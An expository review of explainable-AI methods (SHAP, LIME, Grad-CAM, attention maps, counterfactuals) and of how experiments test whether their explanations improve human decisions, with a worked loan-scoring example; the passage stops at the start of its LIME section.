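# SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, attention maps and counterfactuals compared as aids to human decisions

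## The five kinds of explanation and the decisions they are meant to support

Explainable AI is a field of research into methods for showing people why an AI system produced a given output. Much of it concerns people such as loan officers, doctors and judges, who get a recommendation from a program that is sometimes wrong and have to decide whether to follow it. An explanation beside the recommendation should help them tell good advice from bad. Researchers have proposed many methods for producing explanations, and five are especially common: SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM, attention maps and counterfactual explanations. They show people quite different things, so the practical question is which of them, if any, lead to better decisions.

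A model here means a program that has learned from past examples to turn an input into an output, such as a loan application into a score or a chest X-ray into a diagnosis. The parts of the input are called features. In a loan application these might be income, debt and years in the current job; in a text they are words, and in an image they are pixels or patches of pixels. Some models are simple enough to read directly. If each feature adds or subtracts a fixed number of points, the list of points shows everything the model does. A neural network with millions of internal numbers can't be read this way, so people who want to understand its output mostly use post-hoc explanations, which someone produces after training without changing the model.

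An explanation can cover one case (a local explanation) or the model as a whole (a global one). *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), which introduced LIME, points out that a feature can be important across all cases but unimportant in the case at hand, or the other way round. Someone deciding about a single applicant needs a local explanation, which all five methods can provide.

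### What each method produces

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, produces a short list of features, each weighted for or against the model's output. It works on tables, text and images because it only has to run the model, without access to its internals. In an example from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has the flu, and LIME marks sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The weights come from a surrogate model, a simple formula that approximates the complex model for patients similar to this one.

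SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) also gives each feature a score. The scores add up to the difference between the model's actual output and the output one would expect knowing none of the features. Each score is a Shapley value, a quantity from game theory, which here is the feature's average effect on the output over all the orders in which the features can be added. Three earlier methods had already applied Shapley values to models. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, observed that those three, LIME and two other methods all explain an output as a sum with one term per feature, and proved that among explanations of this form only Shapley values satisfy a short list of desirable properties. SHAP can be applied to many kinds of model, but it is usually used on tables. Lai, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision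 Making*, surveyed experiments on people deciding with AI assistance, and the ones with SHAP concerned loan risk, income and students' grades.

Researchers call these scores feature attributions. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (Rong, Leemann and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 97 papers with user studies and found that feature attributions were the most common type of explanation.

Grad-CAM (Gradient-weighted Class Activation Mapping) produces a heatmap over an image, strongest over the regions that counted most towards a chosen label. It needs a convolutional neural network, which scans an image with small filters, so it is used mainly on pictures. *Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) introduced the method with a photograph of a dog and a cat, on which the map for "cat" covers the cat and leaves out the dog. The map is coarse, with only 14 by 14 cells for two of the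 standard networks of the time, so it can show roughly where the evidence lies but not which detail of the fur or the ear mattered. This kind of heatmap is called a saliency map, and it too is an attribution, but to regions of the image instead of named features.

An attention map displays attention weights, the shares that one layer of a model gives to different positions in its input when it combines information from them. People mostly use these maps for text, but also lay them over images. The idea comes from machine translation. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, built a network that recalculated the weights on the English words for every French word it produced. The weights for each French word add up to 1 and set the proportions in which the network mixes the source words. The weights looked sensible when plotted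 as a grid. For "European Economic Area", the weight moved first to "Area" to produce "zone" and then backwards through the phrase, as French word order requires. Bahdanau and colleagues took the grid to show which source words mattered more for each word of the translation.

LIME's surrogate, SHAP's averages and Grad-CAM's heatmap all come from an extra calculation that is not used to produce the model's output. Attention weights are part of the model's own computation, so Lai and colleagues class attention as a built-in explanation. Even so, researchers have disputed since 2019 whether an attention map accurately shows how the model reached its output.

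A counterfactual explanation is an altered version of the input that would have led to a different decision. Unlike the other four kinds, it contains no scores. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a loan applicant who is told that the bank refused because their income was £30,000 and would have approved the loan if it had been £45,000. They had automated decisions about people in mind, and most applications are to tables of personal data. Ideally the change is as small as possible, but they think several different counterfactuals will often help more than the smallest one alone, because the smallest may involve something the person cannot alter.

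The statement about income describes only the model. Wachter and colleagues illustrate this with a believer in astrology who finds a person trustworthy because that person is a Capricorn. The believer would no longer think so if the person had a different birthday, but that doesn't show that Capricorns are trustworthy. Similarly, a correct counterfactual can show what a loan decision depended on without showing that the bank was right to let it depend on that.

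### What people want explanations for

People want explanations for several reasons besides making better decisions, and a method that serves one purpose may not serve another. *GFGE* (2026), which proposes a common framework for explanation methods, groups these purposes by who wants the explanation. A developer may want to inspect the data or the structure of the model. An expert in the field wants to know whether a prediction agrees with what the field knows, and the person affected wants to know why the model made that prediction or what could change it.

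The original LIME paper gives a good example of using an explanation for debugging. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it got 94% of held-out messages right. LIME's explanation of one message put weight on words like "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" occurred in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier had learned a quirk of the collection and would have failed elsewhere. This was valuable to the developer, who learned not to trust the model, but nobody in the example had to decide about a particular message using the classifier's advice.

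Rong and colleagues distinguish understanding a model from trust, usability and the joint performance of person and AI. They also separate the feeling of understanding from understanding that a researcher has tested, for instance by asking people to predict the model's output. In the studies they reviewed, explanations tended to increase the feeling, while the results on tested understanding were mixed. Even a person who could always predict the model's output might still follow it when it is wrong.

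Explanations can also serve the person affected by a decision. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) distinguishes recourse, which concerns how an applicant might get a different answer in future, from contestability, which concerns the prediction already made. It treats the justification for using the model at all as a third matter. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that post-hoc methods cannot support a genuine challenge, because disputing a LIME or SHAP explanation means disputing a separately constructed approximation of the model. This seems right about LIME's surrogate but is less convincing about counterfactuals, because anyone with access to the model can run the altered application through it and see whether the decision changes.

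Legal disclosure is probably furthest from the loan officer's problem. Wachter and colleagues (2017) found no legally binding right to explanation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, and *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* objects that such rights, as data protection rules usually frame them, do not require the explanation to match the model. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, borrows a distinction from legal realism between the influences that move a judge, including intuition and personal bias, and the legal reasons the judge then gives. A bank might therefore meet a duty to give reasons with a text that would not help its own staff.

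The staff need to make more correct decisions with the explanation than with the model's advice alone. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues thought it clear that a doctor would be much better placed to decide with an intelligible explanation. Across the experiments since then, the average benefit has been small.

In the flu example, the doctor can use the list of symptoms because the doctor already knows what flu looks like and would notice an absurd reason. Lai and colleagues distinguish tasks in which the model imitates a human skill from tasks in which it predicts later events. In the first kind, such as recognising objects in ordinary photographs, the correct answer comes from human judgement, so people have little to gain from advice. In the second, such as predicting who will repay a loan or commit another offence, people are often poor at guessing the answer, and a model may pick up real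 patterns that nobody had noticed. But the person reading the explanation then has trouble telling a real pattern from an accident of the data, which is the judgement the explanation was supposed to make possible.

Selvaraju and colleagues made the related suggestion that the aim of an explanation should depend on how the AI compares with people. When the AI is weaker, explanations should help researchers find its failures. When it is about as good, they should help users trust it to the right degree. When it is much better, as in chess, they should teach people to make better decisions themselves. A decision aid usually falls near the middle of that range, though a less skilled user with a strong model might benefit more from being taught.

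### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation's faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model computed, and its plausibility is how convincing it looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complain that researchers routinely confuse the two, and give an example where this would be dangerous. A judge sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and assumes the explanation shows the model's real reasoning. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge may be worse off than with one that looked like nonsense.

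An explanation can improve people's decisions without being faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg show this with an invented example. Suppose a system highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when the model is wrong. Users will find the highlighted words more convincing than the punctuation, so they will follow the model when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong. Their decisions improve even though the highlighting does not show which parts of the text the model used.

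The example is extreme, but the same logic applies to other cases. Any link between how convincing the explanations look and how often the model is right will help users, whether or not the explanations are faithful. An experiment on decisions therefore cannot show that an explanation is faithful. Asking people whether it looks right cannot show this either, because a person who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. Faithfulness has to be tested on the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg also think those tests should measure the degree of faithfulness, since an explanation simplifies the model and so will be wrong about it somewhere.

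Even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help the user, because it may be too long to read or may show that the model relied on something the user cannot assess. In a decision aid, a highly plausible explanation is worrying when the advice is wrong, because it makes the mistake easier to accept. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) calls the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations an ethical issue.

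### A loan application with three problems

We can use a small invented example to compare the methods on the same numbers. A bank's model scores each loan applicant, and the bank approves those who score 50 or more. A baseline applicant, with no problems on file, scores 70. The applicant we want to explain has high debt (D), missed payments (M) and a short time in the current job (T). The model's scores for every combination of these three problems are as follows.

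| Problems on file | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | Approve |
| D | 60 | Approve |
| M | 50 | Approve |
| T | 65 | Approve |
| D and M | 30 | Refuse |
| D and T | 55 | Approve |
| M and T | 45 | Refuse |
| D, M and T | 25 | Refuse |

With all three problems the applicant scores 25, which is 45 points below the baseline, and the model recommends refusal.

Short job tenure always lowers the score by 5 points, but the effect of high debt depends on payment history. High debt lowers the score by 10 points for an applicant who has always paid on time (70 to 60) and by 20 for one who has missed payments (50 to 30). So it isn't obvious how many of the 45 lost points are due to debt, and any method that gives each feature a single number needs a rule for dividing up the points lost only when high debt and missed payments occur together. A counterfactual explanation doesn't need such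 a rule, because it only has to find a row of the table where the decision is different.

Grad-CAM does not apply here because there is no image or convolutional network, and a simple scoring model like this one has no attention weights. The table also does not show whether this applicant would repay, which is what the loan officer most needs to know. The officer can have a correct explanation of why the score is 25 and still have to judge whether 25 fairly reflects the risk.

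## How to test whether an explanation improves decisions

To test whether an explanation helps a loan officer make better decisions, a researcher can take old cases with known outcomes, such as loans that borrowers have since repaid or defaulted on, and ask people to decide them with different kinds of help. What the results mean depends mostly on which kinds of help the researcher compares and which mistakes they count.

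### The conditions to compare

Such a test can include four conditions: people decide alone, the AI decides alone, people see the AI's advice without an explanation (AI-only support), or people see the advice with an explanation. Lai and Tan (2018) reported results for all four in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, where the task was to tell genuine hotel reviews from fakes written by paid writers. People working alone were right 51.1% of the time, about what guessing would give, and the model alone was right 87% of the time. People were right 61.9% of the time when they saw the model's prediction, and 72.5% when they also saw a heatmap of the ten words that weighed most in the model.

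The explanation's own effect is the difference between people who saw only the model's verdict and people who also saw the heatmap, which here is 10.6 points. Comparing people working alone with those who had the heatmap gives a gain of 21 points, but the verdict alone accounts for about half of that. The 10.6-point estimate is fair only if people are randomly assigned to conditions and nothing else on the screen differs. Results for people alone and for the model alone are still useful because they show whether combining the two is worthwhile. In the hotel experiment it was not, since a website that accepted every verdict would have been right 87% of the time.

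Adding an explanation to AI advice can also change decisions in two ways. People may learn something about the model from it, or its mere presence may make the advice look more trustworthy. Researchers can separate these effects with a placebo explanation, which looks like an explanation but carries no information about the model. Lai and Tan made one by highlighting words at random. People followed the model's verdict on 73.4% of reviews with random highlighting, significantly more often than with no highlighting, and on 78.7% with the real heatmap. Dinu, Bigham and Kolter later used a placebo in an experiment on feature attributions.

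Other research on software has also found placebo effects. *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (2022) collected 27 publications on placebo effects in user studies, but only four of the studies compared a sham system with a working one. In one experiment from that literature, researchers gave people buttons that supposedly regulated their social media content intelligently. The buttons gave them no real control, but increased their feelings of control and their trust in the system.

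A placebo such as random highlighting is an imperfect control. The highlights will often fall on words like "the", and people may discount them because they look odd. The real heatmap would then do better partly because it looks more plausible, whether or not people learned anything about the model from it.

### Following right advice and following wrong advice

Suppose an AI advises loan officers on whether to approve or refuse 100 applications, and its advice is right in 80 cases and wrong in 20. Because there are only two options, an officer who overrides wrong advice always makes the right decision. One group of officers decides all 100 cases without explanations, and another decides them with explanations. These are the average results for each group.

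| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice followed (of 80) | 72 | 76 |
| Right advice rejected (of 80) | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice overridden (of 20) | 8 | 4 |
| Wrong advice followed (of 20) | 12 | 16 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 80 | 80 |

Accuracy is 80% in both groups, so a researcher who measured only accuracy would miss how the explanations changed the officers' decisions. With explanations, overreliance (following the AI's advice when it is wrong) rose from 60% of the wrong recommendations to 80%, while underreliance (rejecting the advice when it is right) fell from 10% of the right recommendations to 5%. The officers made four more correct decisions when the AI was right and four fewer when it was wrong. Whether the bank is better or worse off depends on what each mistake costs. If the wrong advice was mostly to approve people who then defaulted,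 the explanations may well have lost it money.

Complementary performance means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. If the officers alone would get 65 cases right, 80 is a clear improvement for them, but the AI alone would also have got 80, so neither column shows complementary performance. To beat the AI, the officers would have to override wrong advice in more cases than they reject right advice, and in both columns the two counts are equal.

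*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports a milder real case. Written explanations raised appropriate reliance, the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice, by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But when the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations' effect on how often people followed the AI also did not differ measurably between right and wrong advice. The results therefore show no sign that people became better at telling right advice from wrong.

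Counting how often people agree with the AI also overstates its influence, because they would have reached many of the same answers alone. Researchers can avoid this problem by asking for a decision before showing the advice and again afterwards. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments with objective measures of appropriate reliance, 20 of which used this procedure. In cases where the person and the AI initially disagreed, researchers can then measure how often people switch to the AI's answer when the AI is right, and how often they keep their own answer when they were right.

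In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people shown examples of similar cases switched to correct advice more often than people shown feature attributions, but kept their own correct answers less often than people shown no explanation. Both estimates are very imprecise, and the rise in switching could be anywhere from 0.3% to 32.9%. A drawback of the two-step procedure is that people who have already committed to an answer may treat the advice differently from people who see it straight away.

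A person can show overreliance without making a mistake. If nothing on the screen distinguishes the 20 wrong recommendations from the 80 right ones, the officer's best policy is to follow all of them, which counts as 100% overreliance. Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, give the example of taking an umbrella because rain is forecast as likely, which isn't a bad decision even if the day turns out dry. They argue that researchers can call a decision biased only if the participants had enough information, including how the researchers would score their answers, for an ideal reasoner to find the best choice. Of 39 recent studies that claimed to find shortcomings in people's AI-assisted decisions, only 10 met this standard in any condition.

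This criticism affects the claim that the officers should have known better. The comparison between the two groups of officers still shows what the explanations changed, because assignment was random.

### Preference, trust and predicting the AI

Testing whether an explanation improves decisions takes time and requires cases with known outcomes. Researchers have therefore often asked people how much they trust the AI, which explanation they prefer, or what they expect the AI to answer instead.

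Trust is an attitude towards a system as a whole, while overreliance and underreliance depend on what a person does in each case. Raees and Papangelis note that someone may distrust a system and still have to rely on it, or trust a mostly accurate one without checking individual recommendations. In the 100-case example, the officers follow 84 recommendations without explanations and 92 with them. They would probably also report more trust when given explanations, though their decisions are no better.

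Self-reports are also a rough guide to behaviour. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people who reported relying more on the AI did follow its advice more often, but the correlation was only 0.425, so the ratings accounted for about 18% of the variation in how much they followed it. Neither measure shows whether they followed the right advice.

Asking people to predict the AI's output measures simulatability. Their predictions can at least be marked right or wrong, but only against the model's output. As in the earlier loan example, an officer can know the model's scores without knowing who will repay.

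Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether these substitutes lead to the same conclusions as a test of decisions. Participants saw 24 photographs of plates of food. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was right 75% of the time. Its explanations either showed four plates it classed as similar or listed the main ingredients it had detected. In the prediction experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and had to say what the AI would decide. In the decision experiment, a separate sample of 102 people judged the fat content themselves: 18 without any AI, 19 with the AI's advice alone and 65 with advice and explanations. Everyone in the prediction experiment, and the 65 people given explanations in the decision experiment,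 saw both styles of explanation.

In the prediction experiment, people were right 64% of the time whether the AI explained itself with examples or with lists of ingredients, and 62% preferred the AI that showed examples. In the decision experiment, 63% preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65% trusted it more. People did about equally well with the two styles when the AI was right, but when it was wrong, they gave the correct answer 48% of the time with lists and 63% with examples. A designer who relied on the prediction scores would therefore have found no difference between the styles, and one who relied on trust or preference in the decision experiment would have chosen the style that led to more wrong answers when the AI was wrong.

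Buçinca and colleagues think that attention explains the difference, because predicting the AI's answer requires studying the explanation, while people can make a decision while barely looking at it. They also had 11 people make the decisions while thinking aloud, and 8 of them preferred the examples, as most people had in the prediction experiment. Talking through each decision may have made participants more attentive than they would otherwise have been, so an interview study of a decision aid can mislead researchers about how people use it at work.

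Accuracy was 46% without the AI, 68% with AI support alone and 74% when explanations were added. This is encouraging, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time, so again there was no complementary performance. The explanations came from a simulated system, not from any of the five methods compared here. The experiment shows that the substitutes can lead to the wrong conclusion, so they are unsafe as the only evidence, but it can't show how often this happens.

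### How much there was to gain

When an explanation fails to improve decisions, the explanation may be poor, or there may have been little room for improvement. In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) try to distinguish these cases by comparing the observed gain with the gain an ideal user could achieve. The researcher must first specify the possible states of the world, the possible actions and a score for each combination. For a doctor considering a biopsy, for example, the score might be 1 for a biopsy that finds disease, 0 for an unnecessary biopsy and a value in between for no biopsy.

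Now imagine an ideal user who knows only how common each state is and always takes the action with the best average score. Call that average $R_0$. Another ideal user also makes perfect use of everything on record about each case and reaches $R_X$. The most that anyone could gain from the information is then

$$\Delta = R_X - R_0 .$$

Real people already use some of this information without an explanation. If $R_H$ is the score that an ideal user could reach knowing only those people's decisions, then $R_X - R_H$ is the gain that remains possible. The observed gain is the average score of people with the explanation minus the average score of people without it.

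Guo and colleagues prove that an explanation is worthless to an ideal user who already has the case's features and the model's prediction. The software computes the explanation from only those two things, so it adds no information. Explanations can help real people only because people don't make full use of the information they have. For instance, a highlighted word may draw attention to evidence the reader would have overlooked. A researcher can therefore estimate the potential gain before choosing an explanation method.

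In the 100-case example, suppose an ideal user could have recognised 10 of the 20 wrong recommendations without rejecting any right ones, and so got 90 cases right. The officers got 80 right without explanations and no more with them, so they made none of the 10 possible gains. If the ideal user could have got only 81 right, we could conclude very little about the explanations from the same result.

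Guo and colleagues applied the method to Lai and Tan's data on fake hotel reviews. Without an explanation, people achieved only about a fifth of the ideal gain. The real heatmap improved accuracy over the verdict alone by 10 points (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), examples of similar reviews by 8 (4 to 11) and the random heatmap by 7 (3 to 10). By these figures, the best display achieved roughly a quarter of the remaining gain.

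Guo and colleagues describe the real heatmaps as LIME explanations, but Lai and Tan took the highlighted words from the weights of the model itself, a linear model that adds up a weight for each word. LIME would probably have picked many of the same words for such a simple model, but the participants never saw its output, so the experiment should not count as a test of LIME.

The random heatmap can't have helped anyone understand the model, yet it produced about two thirds of the real heatmap's gain. This is probably because the model was far better at the task than the people were, so anything that led them to follow it more often improved their accuracy. People with the real heatmap followed the model's verdict on 78.7% of the reviews and got 72.5% right. Someone who followed it on a random 78.7% and gave the opposite answer on the rest would get about 71% right (0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 ×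 0.13). So nearly all of their accuracy could have come from how often they followed the model, with very little from knowing when to follow it.

Lai and Tan found that people did at least as well when a plain sentence told them the model was 87% accurate as when they saw the heatmap. With that sentence and no explanation, 74.6% of their answers were correct. Even a false statement that the model was right only 50% of the time led to better results than the model's prediction alone. If the model had been less accurate than the people it advised, the same displays would presumably have made their answers worse.

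Guo and colleagues also reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive. The explanations changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points and contained almost no useful information that people's own decisions did not already reflect. Guo and colleagues think their method would have predicted the disappointing result. Testing a small group without explanations first would have been enough to find this out.

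The estimates of the ideal gain need more caution than the observed gains. With long texts or X-rays, every case is unique, so an "ideal user" fitted to the data could appear perfect by memorising the answers. Guo and colleagues avoid this by grouping similar cases, but the result then depends partly on the grouping. They also had to recreate the explanations for the hotel reviews, because the published data did not include the ones that participants saw. A doctor who has examined the patient may also know things that are not on record, in which case $R_X$ underestimates the best achievable score. Guo and colleagues propose checking whether adding people's decisions to the recorded features improves the ideal user's score.

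### How many people an experiment needs

The smaller the effect, the more participants it takes to find it. Researchers usually express the size as a standardised mean difference, written $d$, which is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. By convention they accept a 5% risk of announcing an effect that doesn't exist (the significance level) and want an 80% chance of detecting one that does (the power). For two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is approximately

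$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2} \approx \frac{15.7}{d^2},$$

where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. A medium-sized difference of 0.5 therefore needs about 63 people per group. A difference of 0.09, the average effect of explanations across pooled experiments, needs about 1,940 per group, or nearly 3,900 in all. A placebo group would add another 1,940, and the difference between a real explanation and a placebo may well be smaller still.

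Most experiments are much smaller than this. Lai and Tan had 80 people in each condition, which gives 80% power to detect a difference of about 0.44 standard deviations. The food experiment compared 19 people with AI-only support to 65 with explanations, which gives the same power only for differences of at least about 0.73. If an experiment that small finds no effect, it is weak evidence that explanations don't help.

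Having each person decide more cases makes that person's average more reliable, but it doesn't replace recruiting more people, because one person's answers tend to resemble each other. Buçinca and colleagues reported that explanations improved accuracy (p = 0.02). The numbers they give with that test match 84 people times 24 photographs, which suggests that it treated 2,016 answers as independent. The true uncertainty is probably larger than the p-value implies, although they repeated both experiments and got the same main results.

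A within-subject design, in which every person works both with and without explanations, needs fewer people because it compares each person with themselves. If people's scores in the two conditions correlate at 0.5, detecting a difference of 0.09 takes about 970 people in total, compared with 3,900 in a between-subject design. But people learn as they go. Someone who has seen explanations for 50 loans may have noticed that the model is unreliable for the self-employed, and will remember this when working without explanations.

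Researchers deal with order effects by having half the participants start in each condition. This cancels out ordinary practice and fatigue effects, but not learning that carries over in only one direction, so a between-subject design is safer when participants are likely to learn from the explanations. Buçinca and colleagues combined the two designs, comparing explanations with AI-only support between separate groups and the two styles of explanation within the same people, in alternating order. The AI made its errors at questions 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 and 23 for everyone, so each half contained three errors and nobody met a run of bad advice earlier than anyone else.

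### Cases, incentives and participants

The choice of cases can reverse an experiment's result. In the 100-case example, explanations raised the share of right advice that officers followed from 90% to 95% and cut the share of wrong advice they overrode from 40% to 20%. With an AI that is right in 80% of cases, these changes cancel out. If the officers behaved the same way with an AI that was right in 90% of cases, explanations would raise their accuracy from 85% to 87.5%. With an AI that was right in 60%, explanations would lower it from 70% to 65%. Including extra errors lets researchers measure overreliance more precisely, but the overall accuracy then no longer applies to the real system, and participants may notice the errors and become more suspicious than they would be at work. The safest choice is a random sample of the cases on which the decision aid will be used.

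Some researchers invent the task. Lai and colleagues describe experiments in which people recommend medicines or recipes to aliens. Nobody has background knowledge about aliens, so laypeople can take part and the researcher controls everything they know about the task. But an alien task removes the kind of background knowledge that let the doctor in the flu example judge the list of symptoms.

Participants also need an incentive to try, and the reward affects what they aim for. Lai and Tan paid 5 cents per review and a 40% bonus for each correct answer, which rewards accuracy and treats both kinds of error alike. Hullman and colleagues advise using the same scoring rule to reward people and to evaluate their decisions, because otherwise people may be judged by a different standard from the one they were rewarded for meeting. In a loan experiment, this means setting the relative cost of a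 default and a lost customer beforehand and telling participants what it is.

Professionals may respond differently from laypeople. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, conclude that people who know the field rely less on explanations of single cases, since they can often decide from the raw data, and are more interested in how the model works overall. They found many contradictions between studies, for example on whether counterfactuals help users or just give them more work. They blame these partly on vague task descriptions and too little testing with intended users. They want researchers to report participants' expertise in the subject, in AI and in data analysis separately. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used novices. Laypeople are reasonable participants for testing an aid meant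 for the public, but a hospital that wants to know whether heatmaps help its radiologists will have to test radiologists, and finding even 63 of them for each group is difficult.

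## How SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM assign importance, and how to check the result

Before recruiting anyone for an experiment, a developer can use just the model and some cases to check whether an explanation is faithful to the model. However, passing such checks is a poor guide to whether the explanation will help people make better decisions. The meaning of a good result also depends on how the method calculates its scores, which SHAP, LIME and Grad-CAM do in quite different ways.

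### SHAP: averaging over the orders

The loan applicant with high debt (D), missed payments (M) and a short time in the current job (T) scores 25, and the baseline applicant scores 70. To divide the 45-point difference among the three problems, SHAP starts from the baseline, adds the problems one at a time and records how far the score falls at each step. High debt lowers the score more when it is added after missed payments, so SHAP averages each problem's drop over all six possible orders.

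| Order of adding | D | M | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| D, M, T | −10 | −30 | −5 |
| D, T, M | −10 | −30 | −5 |
| T, D, M | −10 | −30 | −5 |
| M, D, T | −20 | −20 | −5 |
| M, T, D | −20 | −20 | −5 |
| T, M, D | −20 | −20 | −5 |
| Average | −15 | −25 | −5 |

The averages add up to −45, as they should. Ten of the lost points arise only when high debt and missed payments occur together, and SHAP splits these points equally between the two.

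For a model with $n$ features, let $F$ be the set of all features and $v(S)$ the model's output when only the features in the set $S$ have the applicant's values. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in $S$ come before $i$. High debt comes first in a third of the orders (−10), second after missed payments in a sixth (−20), second after job tenure in a sixth (−10), and last in a third (−20). The weighted sum is −15.

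Lundberg and Lee prove that only Shapley values satisfy three properties. Local accuracy requires the scores and the baseline output to add up to the model's actual output. Missingness requires a feature that is missing from the input to get a score of zero. Consistency requires that a feature's score not fall if the model is changed so that it responds at least as strongly to that feature as before, whatever the other features are. The proof assumes that someone has already chosen $v$.

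### The choice of baseline

The bank could compare the same applicant with someone who scores 50 and whose only problem is missed payments. Both have missed payments, so this feature now gets 0. High debt gets −20 and job tenure −5, which together account for the 25-point difference. Missed payments had been the most important feature and now get no importance, although neither the model nor the applicant has changed.

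Both explanations are correct. One compares the applicant with someone who has a clean record, and the other with someone who has also missed payments. Lundberg and Lee start from the model's average output, which in practice is the average over a sample of past cases. If each problem affected half of the bank's applicants, independently of the others, the average score would be 50 and the three problems would get −8.75, −13.75 and −2.5. An officer who sees only a bar chart can't tell which comparison it uses, so the screen should name it.

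### Removing a feature when features are correlated

A model that takes three inputs won't run on two, so "removing" a feature means replacing its value with another. When the baseline is a sample of past cases, marginal Shapley values use replacements drawn from the whole sample, regardless of what is known about the applicant. Conditional Shapley values use replacements drawn only from cases that match the applicant on the known features. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls these the interventional and observational versions.

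The two versions differ when features are correlated. For example, a simpler loan model might start from 70, subtract 20 for missed payments and ignore the applicant's postcode. Half of past applicants had missed payments, and all of them lived in the north while everyone else lived in the south. The average score is 60. A northern applicant with missed payments scores 50, so the explanation has to account for a score 10 points below average.

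The marginal version assigns all 10 points to missed payments and none to the postcode. In the conditional version, learning that the applicant lives in the north lowers the expected score to 50, because every northerner in the data had missed payments. The fact considered first gets the full 10-point drop, so each gets −5 on average. An officer would then see a chart that attributes half the drop to the postcode, which the model never used, and could raise a false alarm about discrimination.

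The marginal version has a different weakness. It runs the model on southerners with missed payments, and because no such people exist in the data, a complex model's output for them may be more or less arbitrary. *shapr* (2025), which describes software for the conditional version, warns that marginal values can mislead when features depend strongly on each other. But the conditional version requires knowing how the features vary together. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that this is usually unknown and has to be estimated from data.

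Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP using the conditional version, then suggested simplifying the calculation by assuming that features are independent. That assumption turns the conditional version into the marginal one, so a chart labelled "SHAP" may show either. The marginal version seems better for finding out what the model did with its inputs, provided that the model doesn't behave too strangely on unrealistic cases.

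### A decisive feature with a score of zero

Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, argue that the usual choice of $v$ is wrong even without correlated features. One of their examples is a model with two yes/no features. If the first feature is "yes", the output is always 1. If the first is "no", the output is 1.5 when the second is "yes" and −0.5 when the second is "no". The case to explain has "yes" for both features, so its output is 1.

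The average output over all four combinations is 0.75. If SHAP starts with the first feature, the expected output rises to 1, a gain of 0.25. If it starts with the second feature, the expected output rises to 1.25, and adding the first feature then lowers it to 1, a loss of 0.25. The first feature's score is the average of its two changes, 0, and the second feature's score is +0.25. Yet the first feature alone guarantees an output of 1, and once it is known, the second makes no difference. Létoffé and colleagues give similar examples in which the model's output varies smoothly, so the problem isn't limited to yes/no features.

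The zero is a correct average of two opposite effects, but most people would misread it as "this feature didn't matter".

Their remedy, nuSHAP, keeps the Shapley formula but changes $v$. A set of features counts as 1 if fixing those features guarantees the same decision, and as 0 otherwise. In the original loan example, missed payments together with either of the other problems guarantee a refusal, while no other pair and no single problem does. Missed payments therefore get 2/3, and high debt and job tenure get 1/6 each. SHAP gave high debt three times the score of job tenure because it was dividing up points, but nuSHAP scores them equally because either one, together with missed payments, guarantees a refusal.

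Létoffé and colleagues also compared the five top-ranked features from SHAP and nuSHAP on 11 datasets, using an overlap score from 0 to 1. The average overlap was close to 0 for images of handwritten digits but 0.84 for a small dataset of iris flowers, so their conclusion that the two rankings were essentially uncorrelated is too strong. nuSHAP is also their own definition of importance, so a low overlap shows only that the two definitions differ in practice. They have a better case for asking scientists to re-examine studies that drew conclusions from SHAP, since readers may have taken a score near zero to mean that a feature was irrelevant.

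### LIME: fitting a simple formula near one case

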